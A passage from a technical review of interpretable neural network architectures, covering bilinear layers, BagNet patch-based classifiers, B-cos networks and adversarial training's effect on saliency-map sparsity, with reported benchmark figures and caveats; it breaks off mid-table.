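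Using bilinear layers appears to reduce performance only slightly. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) cites Shazeer's 2020 finding that, in language models, they do at least as well per parameter as ReLU or GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues trained models of about 30 million parameters on simple stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which needed 6 percent fewer passes to match the bilinear result. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336 respectively. However, a bilinear layer needs a second weight matrix. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), this adds 33 percent to the whole model's parameter count, or 8 percent if the layer is made narrower.

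Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing SwiGLU model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to use bilinear layers. They gradually flattened its gates into constants over 120 million tokens of text, then trained it on another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control model with the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking. A developer could try bilinear layers this way without training a new model from scratch, though results from a model this small are weak evidence of how much the conversion would raise the loss at the scale of today's leading systems.

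## Small receptive fields

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect its value. In most image classifiers, the last layers have receptive fields as large as the whole image, so it is hard to tell which region produced a score. BagNet avoids this by scoring small patches separately and averaging the scores. Its heatmap is therefore part of the computation, and it does far better on the IDSDS than any post-hoc method does on a standard ResNet-50, although the test favors networks of this kind. The design lowers accuracy on ImageNet by about eight percentage points, but has almost no effect on accuracy in some medical tasks, where the signs of disease are small.

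### How BagNet classifies an image

A 3×3 convolution combines each position with its eight neighbors, so each layer of them widens the receptive field. A 1×1 convolution uses only one position and leaves the receptive field unchanged. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced many of the 3×3 convolutions in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 convolutions. This limited the receptive field of the last convolutional layer to 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels.

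BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. The logit for class $c$ is the average of that class's scores over all $N$ patches:

$$F_c(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_c(p_i)$$

Here $s_c(p_i)$ is the score of patch $p_i$. Arranged by position, the scores for one class form a heatmap whose average is the logit.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that any network that averages its final features and then applies a linear classifier has a logit equal to the average of local scores. The standard ResNet-50 is such a network, but each of its local scores can depend on the whole image, so a high score at one position may come from pixels elsewhere. In BagNet, each score can depend only on the pixels in its patch.

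BagNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6 percent with 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2 percent of a 224-pixel image. With 17-pixel patches it was 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet's. Brendel and Bethge plot the accuracy for 9-pixel patches but don't give the number. The correlation between BagNet's logits and those of VGG-16 was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17 and 0.88 with 33.

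The patches with the highest scores showed that BagNet often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognized book jackets by their lettering, and so confused them with printed T-shirts.

### What happens when a patch is deleted

If an image has only four patches, with scores of 8, 2, 1 and 1 for the correct class, the logit is their average, 3. The first patch contributes 8/4 = 2, and setting its score to zero lowers the logit by exactly that amount, from 3 to 1.

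Blacking out the patch's pixels has a slightly different effect, because BagNet still gives the black patch a score. If that score is 0.4, the logit falls to 1.1, a drop of 1.9. The patches also overlap, so blacking out one can change the scores of others. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a BagNet for eye scans in which a new 33-pixel patch starts every 8 pixels, so most pixels belong to 16 patches. If blacking out the first patch also covers half of the second and lowers its score from 2 to 1, the logit falls to 0.85, a drop of 2.15.

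Overlap also limits when the effects of several deletions add up. If $\delta_i$ is the change made to region $i$, then

$$F(x) - F\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(F(x) - F(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

holds for BagNet as long as the regions are more than $q$ pixels apart. Brendel and Bethge checked how nearly standard networks satisfy the same equation by masking a quarter of each image, first one square at a time and then all at once. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

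A network that satisfies the equation is easy to explain but crude. Brendel and Bethge note that such a network would treat five unconnected wheels as stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

### BagNet's IDSDS and the additivity objection

BagNet-33 reached an IDSDS of 0.797 in the benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, compared with 0.255 for the best post-hoc method on a standard ResNet-50. After fine-tuning for the test, its accuracy was 68.4 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for the ResNet-50. Removing the most important patch from each image lowered BagNet's accuracy by about 13 points, to 55.2 percent, and the ResNet-50's by about 23 points, to 54.0 percent. BagNet's high score therefore can't be due to larger drops being easier to rank, which was one possible explanation for the results without batch normalization.

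Overlap probably explains much of the gap between 0.797 and a perfect score. The IDSDS deletes squares 56 pixels wide from a 224-pixel image. Only about 7 percent of the 33-pixel patches that touch such a square lie entirely inside it. The rest also contain pixels from outside the square, so the heatmap does not determine how much their scores will change.

A serious objection to this comparison is that some of BagNet's advantage comes from the choice of metric. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a single-deletion test assumes that each patch acts independently. This is nearly true of BagNet by design. If its patches did not overlap and lined up with the deleted squares, its heatmap would score 1 automatically. The ResNet-50 could also score 1 if occlusion were used as its attribution method.

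BagNet is additive, which makes claims about single patches correct. In a ResNet, deleting one patch at a time can miss redundant patches, such as two that are each enough to recognize a dog. In BagNet, if two patches are far enough apart that no receptive field covers both, deleting one lowers the logit by the same amount whatever the other contains, and deleting both lowers it by the sum of the two amounts.

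This reply is convincing, but it means that 0.797 mainly reflects how simple BagNet is. The number is weak evidence about how well anyone could explain a network that has to combine distant parts of an image. A test that deletes several patches together would be fairer, and BagNet should still do well on it. Hesse and colleagues ran incremental deletion, but they report those results only for attribution methods on the ResNet-50.

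BagNet's heatmap is also faster to compute than an occlusion map. In Brendel and Bethge's tests, BagNet processed about 155 images per second and a ResNet-50 about 570. Occlusion with 16 patches needs 17 passes per image, so the ResNet-50 would process only about 34 images per second, and its map would be much coarser than BagNet's.

### Using BagNet to study other networks

BagNet's heatmaps can also help explain networks that are not additive. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-ranked small squares in each heatmap and measured the average probability of a network's leading class. A lower probability means that the masked squares mattered more to that network. Masking based on BagNet-17's heatmaps lowered the ResNet-50's probability to 0.263. The best of four attribution methods computed on the ResNet-50 itself lowered it to 0.379, and Integrated Gradients only to 0.492. The masked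 images were unfamiliar to the networks, but this was true for every method. BagNet-17 and the ResNet-50 apparently rely on many of the same small features.

Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, used this similarity to look for flaws in a network whose internals they treated as hidden. They trained a ResNet-50 and a BagNet-17 to detect whether a street scene contained a car, and the networks reached accuracies of 97.5 and 97.0 percent, respectively. They searched for patches that BagNet scored as strong evidence of a car but showed something else, such as trash cans or a curb. Pasting these patches elsewhere in the same images also affected the ResNet-50's predictions. An auditor who had the training data could use this method without access to a model's internals, but it would miss any flaw that BagNet does not share.

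### Why a vision transformer's patches are different

A vision transformer also divides the image into patches, but its patch scores don't offer the same benefit because attention lets patches exchange information from the first layer onward. By the last layer, the vector at a patch of sky may contain information about a bird next to it.

Karjauv measured this mixing by applying each classifier's final layer separately at every position. In two attention-based networks, Swin and MaxViT, at least one background position predicted the object's class in about 90 percent of images. When Karjauv covered the object, the share fell to 36 and 38 percent, so much of the evidence at background positions had come from the object. In a ResNet-50, the share fell only from 34.5 to 28.7 percent.

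Patch scores can even be higher everywhere except on the object. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) compared two accurate ViT-B/16 classifiers trained with different optimization methods. One gave patches on the object a higher average score for the object's class than background patches in 98.4 percent of images, and the other did so in only 6.4 percent. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a toy transformer can follow the same optimal classification rule with weights that produce either pattern. These results show that a patch's score is not a reliable guide to what that part of the image contributed. They don't establish which maps are faithful, because agreement with object outlines measures plausibility.

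*SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) gave a vision transformer a final layer much like BagNet's, in which the logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of patch contributions. On four medical image datasets, this model was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a standard vision transformer. The sum is exact for the last layer's patches, but earlier layers have already mixed information between patches. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate which input patches each last-layer patch depends on, and they describe its results as approximate.

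A high score in that estimate may only mean that two patches look alike, because part of the training rewards the second network for matching a patch's own input. The maps beat four post-hoc methods on average in insertion and deletion tests, but those methods were explaining the standard transformer, and scores from these tests aren't comparable across networks.

### Later patch-based classifiers in medicine

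Early diabetic retinopathy causes small, scattered lesions in the retina, so BagNet suits it well. Djoumessi and colleagues trained a BagNet-33 to detect it, with a penalty that pushed most patch scores toward zero. Its accuracy was 90.6 percent, against 91.4 percent for a ResNet-50. The gap was wider on AUROC, where the BagNet scored 0.904 and the ResNet 0.935. AUROC is the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one. Of ten outside datasets, the BagNet was more accurate on five and the ResNet on the other five.

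Eye doctors had marked lesions in 94 percent of the regions that this BagNet ranked highest, compared with 66 percent for a gradient method on the ResNet-50. The researchers then asked six ophthalmologists to grade difficult images. They were right 61 percent of the time alone, 76 percent with the model's prediction, and 79 percent with both the prediction and the model's highest-scoring patches. Showing the patches cut the average decision time from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds, but the extra gain in accuracy was small.

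Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, removed the overlap by cutting each chest X-ray into 64 separate squares. They passed each square through the same standard network and averaged the logits, so blacking out a square changes only that square's score. A standard network can learn from very small patches. Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022), in *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, trained a ResNet-18 on 8-pixel patches and averaged its predictions, reaching 84.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

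The loss in accuracy depends on the task. The table includes two further comparisons from *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025).

| Task | Measure | Patch-based network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Accuracy | 68.4% (BagNet-33) | 76.9% (ResNet-50) |
| Early diabetic retinopathy | Accuracy | 90.6% (sparse BagNet-33) | 91.4% (ResNet-50) |
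| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | Accuracy | 85.9% (BagNet-33) | 85.7% (ResNet-50) |
| Macular degeneration, six grades | Accuracy | 74.5% (BagNet-33) | 78.2% (ResNet-50) |
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | AUROC | 0.902 (MedicalPatchNet) | 0.911 (EfficientNetV2-S) |

BagNet did worse on macular degeneration, perhaps because the lesions are often larger than a patch. Adding attention after BagNet's patch features raised accuracy on that task from 74.5 to 76.8 percent. It also removed strict locality, since each position in the heatmap can now depend on nearby positions. A sparse version of this hybrid still did best in a patch-removal test on diabetic retinopathy. But the architecture no longer guarantees that the heatmap is faithful, so claims about its faithfulness depend on tests like that one.

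In 48.5 percent of cases, MedicalPatchNet's highest-scoring point fell inside the area that radiologists had marked, compared with 37.6 percent for Grad-CAM on the standard network. Like any comparison with human annotations, this test can penalize a faithful map. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of a network that detects fractures only by the letter "R" printed on the X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the letter and fail the test, while a map that highlighted bones at random would sometimes pass.

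With an exact patch map, however, a miss reveals something about the network. When MedicalPatchNet wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, its map highlighted the patient's chest tube. The network had apparently learned to take this sign of treatment as a sign of the disease. The map is less useful when a bias affects the whole image, such as one scanner's typical contrast, because every patch then gets a similar attribution. The design also can't recognize a condition if the diagnosis requires combining distant signs. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs.

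## Weights that align with the input

A B-cos network consists of units whose output shrinks unless their weights point in the same direction as their input. For any one input, the network's output exactly equals that input multiplied by a single matrix, and training makes the matrix resemble the features the network uses. In most convolutional image classifiers, the design lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. The attribution maps derived from the matrix are exact for the unaltered image, but they predict the effect of removing a patch only slightly better than the best post-hoc method does on a standard network.

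### The B-cos unit

A linear unit without a bias computes

$$w \cdot x = \|w\| \, \|x\| \cos(x, w)$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between weights and input. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Such a unit can give a large output for a badly aligned input simply by having large weights. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, ruled this out by rescaling the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and multiplying by a further power of the cosine:

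$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; \hat{w} \cdot x$$

The exponent $B$ sets how heavily the unit penalizes misalignment. With $B = 1$, it is an ordinary linear unit with rescaled weights. Suppose instead that $B = 2$ and the weight vector is (1, 0). The input (1, 0) is aligned with the weights, so the output is 1. The input (0.6, 0.8) has the same length, but its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With $B = 3$, it would be 0.216. The output never exceeds the length of the input, and equals it only when the input and weights are aligned.

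### One matrix for each input

Once the input is known, so is the cosine, and the unit just multiplies the input by fixed numbers. For (0.6, 0.8) the effective weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), so the two entries contribute 0.36 and 0. In the same way, a whole layer acts on a given input as a matrix. The next layer acts as another matrix, which depends on what the first layer passed on. Multiplying the matrices together gives one matrix for the entire network:

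$$F(x) = \widetilde{W}_L(a_L) \cdots \widetilde{W}_2(a_2)\, \widetilde{W}_1(x)\, x = W(x)\, x$$

Here $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$. Multiplying the row of $W(x)$ for one class by the pixel values, entry by entry, gives a contribution map whose entries sum to that class's logit. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

The same calculation explains any neuron inside the network. Böhle and colleagues found one that responded to watermarks and other text laid over photographs. The 500 images that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, so a watermark was useful for predicting the label.

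A ReLU network without biases also reduces exactly to one matrix per input, but that matrix usually looks like noise to a person. The B-cos unit is meant to change this. A B-cos network can reach its largest possible output only if every unit's weights align with that unit's input. Böhle and colleagues train with a loss that scores each class separately and rewards a large logit for the correct one, which turns the weights toward patterns typical of the class. They illustrate this with a single unit that must separate one cluster of points from another class. When the other class changed, the best weight vector changed a great deal with $B = 1$ but still pointed at the cluster with a large $B$.

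### What the design changes

The network can have no biases, because $W(x)\,x$ would otherwise leave out part of the output. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that bias terms accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits in small B-cos ResNets with batch normalization.

The 2022 networks had no normalization layers. Signals faded from layer to layer, so the researchers multiplied each layer's output by a constant tuned for each architecture. The 2023 networks restored normalization but left out the learned shift, and their batch normalization did not subtract a stored mean after training. Where the normalization divisor depends on the input, the map treats it as a constant.

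Activation functions are optional, because a unit with $B > 1$ is already nonlinear. The 2022 ImageNet networks used MaxOut, which computes two B-cos units and outputs the larger result, while most of the 2023 networks used no activation function. On CIFAR-10, a nine-layer network with $B = 2$ reached 91.5 percent accuracy without MaxOut and 93.2 percent with it. Raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the MaxOut version from 93.8 to 92.4 percent but made its maps better at locating objects.

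Each pixel has six input channels: red, green, blue and one minus each of these. With only the usual three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could not contribute to the output. Six channels also let the direction of a pixel's weights specify a color, so $W(x)$ can be displayed as a color image that often resembles the object.

Attention needs little change because, once the attention weights are known, it is also a matrix acting on the tokens. In their vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues kept ordinary linear layers for queries, keys and values, which worked best. They also kept the position embeddings. These affect the output but don't belong to any pixel, so the pixel map of a B-cos transformer is not quite complete.

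Some networks rebuilt the missing biases anyway. They used the edges of the image to add a large positive amount to every class's logit, and then used the object to subtract from the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, but that was little help in seeing why one class had won. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training target for wrong classes from 0 to one divided by the number of classes, which removes the incentive for very negative logits. (The six-channel encoding offers another possible constant, since a channel and its complement always sum to 1.)

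### Accuracy and localization

In the 2022 paper, the B-cos version of VGG-11 was 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network, while the B-cos versions of ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and Inception were 1.1 to 1.9 points less accurate. Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet-121 to the standard network's 74.4 percent, but MaxOut had doubled its number of parameters, and a version reduced to the standard size reached 73.2 percent. B-cos units also made training and inference up to 60 percent slower.

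Both papers test the maps with a grid pointing game. The tester tiles nine confidently classified photographs of different classes into one image and measures the share of each class's positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. An even spread would score 11 percent. For vision transformers, the grid has four photographs, so an even spread would score 25 percent, and the network processes the grid through a sliding window. The table gives some of the 2023 results. Its last three columns are localization scores, and IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

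| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, B-cos | B-cos map | IG on the B-cos network | IG on the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 57.6% | 39.8% |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
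| ViT-Base with four convolutions first | 76.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

The drop in accuracy is small for older convolutional networks and large transformers, but substantial for small transformers and for ConvNeXt, whose designers had closely tuned its training recipe to the standard version. Part of the drop comes from removing the biases. A standard ResNet-50 trained without biases was 2.4 points less accurate than the B-cos version.

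The localization gains are large, and they don't depend on human annotations. But the game is an easy test, since a map only has to show which of several unrelated photographs the evidence came from. It can also penalize a faithful map, because a neighboring photograph may contain some real evidence for the class.

### Why an exact summary can miss the effect of deletion

Hesse and colleagues measured an IDSDS of 0.314 for a B-cos ResNet-50 that was 75.8 percent accurate after fine-tuning. That is slightly above the 0.255 of the best post-hoc method on a standard ResNet-50 and far below BagNet's 0.797.

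The reason for the gap to BagNet is that $W(x)$ describes one input, and deleting a patch produces a different input with a different matrix. If $x'$ is the image with a patch set to zero, the drop in output is

$$F(x) - F(x') = W(x)\,(x - x') + \big(W(x) - W(x')\big)\, x'$$

The first term is the patch's total in the contribution map. The second is the effect of the change in the matrix, and the map contains no information about it.

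The single unit from before shows how large the second term can be. At (0.6, 0.8), the map gives the second entry a score of 0, even though that entry lowers the output. Setting it to zero leaves (0.6, 0), which is perfectly aligned with the weights, so the output rises from 0.36 to 0.6.

Input×Gradient does reflect this. It gives (0.59, −0.23), which also adds up to 0.36 because the unit is homogeneous of degree 1. Its score for the second entry is close to the true effect of −0.24, but it overstates the first, whose removal lowers the output by only 0.36. LayerNorm creates the same trade-off for the same reason. With $B = 2$, the unit divides by the length of its input, and the B-cos map holds that divisor constant. In a deep network, deleting a patch changes the cosine of every unit that depends on it, and these changes carry through to later layers. In BagNet, deleting a square can change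 only the scores of patches that overlap it.

The B-cos network relies heavily on single patches. Removing the patch that mattered most cut its accuracy by almost 38 points, to 38.3 percent, a far larger drop than for the standard ResNet-50 or BagNet. If large drops are easier to rank, that may explain some of the B-cos network's small lead over post-hoc methods. Removing biases and batch normalization also raised the scores of ordinary networks, so it is unclear how much alignment itself adds.

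### Converting trained networks

Training a B-cos network from scratch makes no use of existing trained models. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert a trained network, treating it as a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and biases. They adapt the first layer to take six channels, the three original ones and their complements, by giving each original channel half its old weight and its complement the negative of that half. This leaves the output unchanged on normalized images. They keep the ReLUs and don't rescale the weights. Then they set $B$ to 2 and all biases to zero in a single step, and fine-tune the network.

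On a ResNet-18, this raised the grid localization score from 21.4 to 87.6 percent. With $B = 2$ but the biases left in, the score reached only 47.2 percent, so much of the gain depended on removing them.

The next table gives ImageNet accuracies. The last column shows how many epochs of fine-tuning the converted network needed to match a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epochs to match |
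|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 46 |
| ResNet-50, better-trained original | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 57 |
| ViT-Large with four convolutions first | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never |

Averaged over twelve networks, converted models were 2.5 points more accurate than models trained from scratch and matched their accuracy 5.2 times faster, not counting the original training. Several converted networks also beat their originals, but they had up to 90 extra epochs of training, so this is weak evidence that B-cos units help accuracy. The better-trained ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points, which is more worrying for a developer with a strong model.

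Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They trained a B-cos version of its ResNet-50 image encoder to reproduce the original's outputs, using ImageNet or a set of captioned web images. The B-cos version classified new kinds of images less accurately than the original but better than an ordinary B-cos network with a linear layer trained to imitate CLIP. A user can see which pixels make an image match a description such as "A photo of a cow". The exact map for that match was spread widely over the image. The sharper maps in the paper give extra weight to the image positions most similar to the text, so they explain a modified score rather than the one CLIP uses.

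### B-cos language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa into B-cos text classifiers. They removed the biases and the tanh in the classification head, set $B$ to 1.5, and fine-tuned the models for the task at the same time. BERT's accuracy fell by about one point on news topics (AG News), from 80.8 to 78.6 percent on hate speech (HateXplain), and from 94.1 to 89.9 percent on film reviews (IMDB), where it made about 70 percent more errors. Another 20 epochs of general pre-training on Wikipedia after the conversion raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.8 percent.

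To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the highest-ranked 10 to 90 percent of tokens and averaged the percentage-point drop in the predicted class's probability, with a larger drop indicating a more faithful attribution.

| Dataset | Best post-hoc method, standard BERT | Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | B-cos map, B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
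| HateXplain | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

Edin and colleagues' objection applies to comparing the first column with the others, because these are unnormalized scores from different networks. The last two columns come from the same network, and between them the B-cos map still scores better on every dataset.

The ablations on HateXplain suggest that these scores depend heavily on the loss function. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss instead of the B-cos loss lowered the score from 59.7 to 49.2, but raised the score on a text version of the grid game from 77.6 to 79.2. Setting $B$ to 1 lowered the first score only to 57.2 but the grid game score to 70.2. Alignment therefore seems to help mainly with assigning evidence to the right passage. Even there, a sampling method applied to the standard BERT did slightly better on film reviews, scoring 71.3 against 70.3 for the B-cos map.

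A larger $B$ makes the network rely on fewer words, which can amplify biases in the data. Annotators had labeled 49 percent of the HateXplain test posts containing "black" as toxic. The standard BERT classified 53 percent as toxic, the B-cos version with $B = 1.5$ classified 57 percent as toxic, and the one with $B = 2.5$ classified 74 percent as toxic. Wang and colleagues argue that the maps make such reliance easier to spot, but they left testing this to later work. They tested only classifiers, not models that generate text.

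### Graphs, concepts and X-rays

Later work extends the design to other kinds of network. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies it to image generators. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a few active concepts. Because the autoencoders have no biases, FaCT can trace contributions exactly from pixels to concepts and from concepts to the output.

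*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) presents graph networks that give every atom of a molecule an exact contribution, provided that each node sums the signals from its neighbors. In one benchmark, a ring with two halogen atoms is attached to a larger molecule. The class depends only on which halogen it is and where the two atoms sit, so an accurate network has to use the eight atoms that make up the ring and its halogens. This makes the benchmark a better test than human annotations. Across their benchmarks, Groß and colleagues report that the networks lose little accuracy and that their attributions match the known answer more closely than those from Integrated Gradients and two methods designed for graphs.

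The results on chest X-rays are less favorable. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) measured how much attribution maps overlap with annotated regions. In one comparison, Grad-CAM on a standard network scored 15.6 percent, the plain B-cos map 1.6 percent, and the best B-cos variant designed to remove visual artifacts 4.6 percent. On a second localization measure, that variant led by 16.2 to 14.1. Both measures test plausibility, so the low overlap doesn't show that the B-cos maps are unfaithful. But a radiologist would probably find them harder to use than the grid scores suggest.

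## Adversarial training and gradient penalties

Adversarial training fits a network to images that an attacker has altered slightly to make it fail. It produces sparser and cleaner gradient maps, because guarding against small alterations is nearly the same as penalizing large gradients. People prefer these maps, but it is less certain that the maps are also more faithful. The best evidence that they are comes from an artificial dataset. Tests on photographs are inconclusive, partly because the training changes the network as well as the map. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 25 percentage points. Penalizing gradients directly gives most of the same protection with about 60 percent of the computation.

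### From attacks to a penalty on gradients

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss $L$ on the training images. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst image near each of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image $x$ with label $y$, and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attack budget. Developers usually approximate the inner maximum by taking several small steps that raise the loss, bringing each pixel back within its limit after every step.

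If $\epsilon$ is small, the loss is nearly linear around the image, with gradient $g$. The attacker then does best by moving every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \approx L(x, y; \theta) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

With three pixels, a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker changes the pixels by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The loss rises by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45, and training minimizes this increase along with the original loss.

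Penalizing the sum of absolute values favors sparse gradients. The gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but their sums are 5 and 7, so the sparse one gets a smaller penalty. If the attack limited the length of the whole change (an L2 attack) rather than the change to each pixel, the penalty would be $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length, which is the same for both.

The penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, while attributions normally use the gradient of a logit. In a two-class network, the loss gradient is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, scaled by the probability of the wrong class, so these two gradients have the same pattern. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes several logit gradients and corresponds less closely to the gradient used for attribution.

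### Why the gradients become sparse

Researchers noticed that adversarial training produces cleaner gradients before they could explain why. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features people can see, such as edges. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found a trade-off between a network's accuracy and the interpretability of its gradients. Chalasani and colleagues (2020) measured the sparsity of attribution maps. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes altering a photograph step by step until a network classifies it as a dog. With a standard network, the result looks like a noisy copy of the original, but with an adversarially trained one, it tends to acquire visible features of a dog.

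Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a more exact version of the sparsity argument for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their training objective has three parts: the average loss, $\epsilon$ times a term for how far an attacker can push the output in the wrong direction, and $\lambda$ times ordinary weight decay. They let the numbers of training examples and neurons grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero at matching rates. (With $n$ examples, $n$ neurons and $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ would do.) A subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a function $f$ with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, it minimizes

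$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, p(x) \, dx + \alpha \, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the sum of absolute gradients, averaged over the data density $p$. In the second term, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the smallest weight decay penalty with which a network of unlimited width could represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda / \epsilon$.

Adversarial training therefore selects among equally accurate classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where both labels are equally likely throughout a central square, so every boundary through the square is equally accurate. Standard training produced a jagged boundary there. Adversarial training produced one made largely of horizontal and vertical stretches, along which the gradient involves only one of the two coordinates. With L2 attacks instead, the boundary ran roughly diagonally.

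The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Training has to come very close to the best possible solution, and the data have to fill the whole input space, which photographs almost certainly don't. The objective equals standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions, which don't include the usual cross-entropy loss. The theorem also requires weight decay to stay comparable in strength to the adversarial term.

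The experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity on the Hoyer scale, which runs from 0 (all entries equally large) to 1 (a single nonzero entry) and does not depend on the gradient's overall size. Adversarial training shrinks the whole gradient, so a count of entries below a fixed threshold could rise even if the gradient were no sparser. On a two-layer network that distinguished frogs from ships, sparsity rose from 0.12 to 0.20 with adversarial training and to 0.22 with the theorem's objective. Weight decay alone left it at about 0.12. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, larger attack budgets also gave sparser gradients.

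The most convincing experiment for the proposed mechanism trained the ResNet-18 against L2 attacks. This made the network more robust but did not make its gradients sparser, and sparsity fell at larger attack budgets. "Sparse" here means that most gradient entries were close to zero, though very few were exactly zero.

### Three ways of training the same network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared three versions of a network on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One version had standard training and one had adversarial training. The third had adversarial training plus a smoothing block, which blurs the activation maps $A$ of an early layer:

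$$\text{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \text{Conv}_{1 \times 1}(\text{Blur}(A))$$

The blur averages each activation with its neighbors, the 1×1 convolution mixes the channels, and adding $A$ back preserves detail. The aim is to remove abrupt changes between neighboring positions, which can make the gradient fluctuate.

All attribution scores in the table are averages over 1,000 test images that the three versions classified correctly. The Gini index measures sparsity from 0 to 1. ROS is relative output stability (lower is better), and ROAD is a deletion test (higher is better). The Gini and ROS columns are for the plain gradient.

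| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini | ROS | ROAD, plain gradient | ROAD, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
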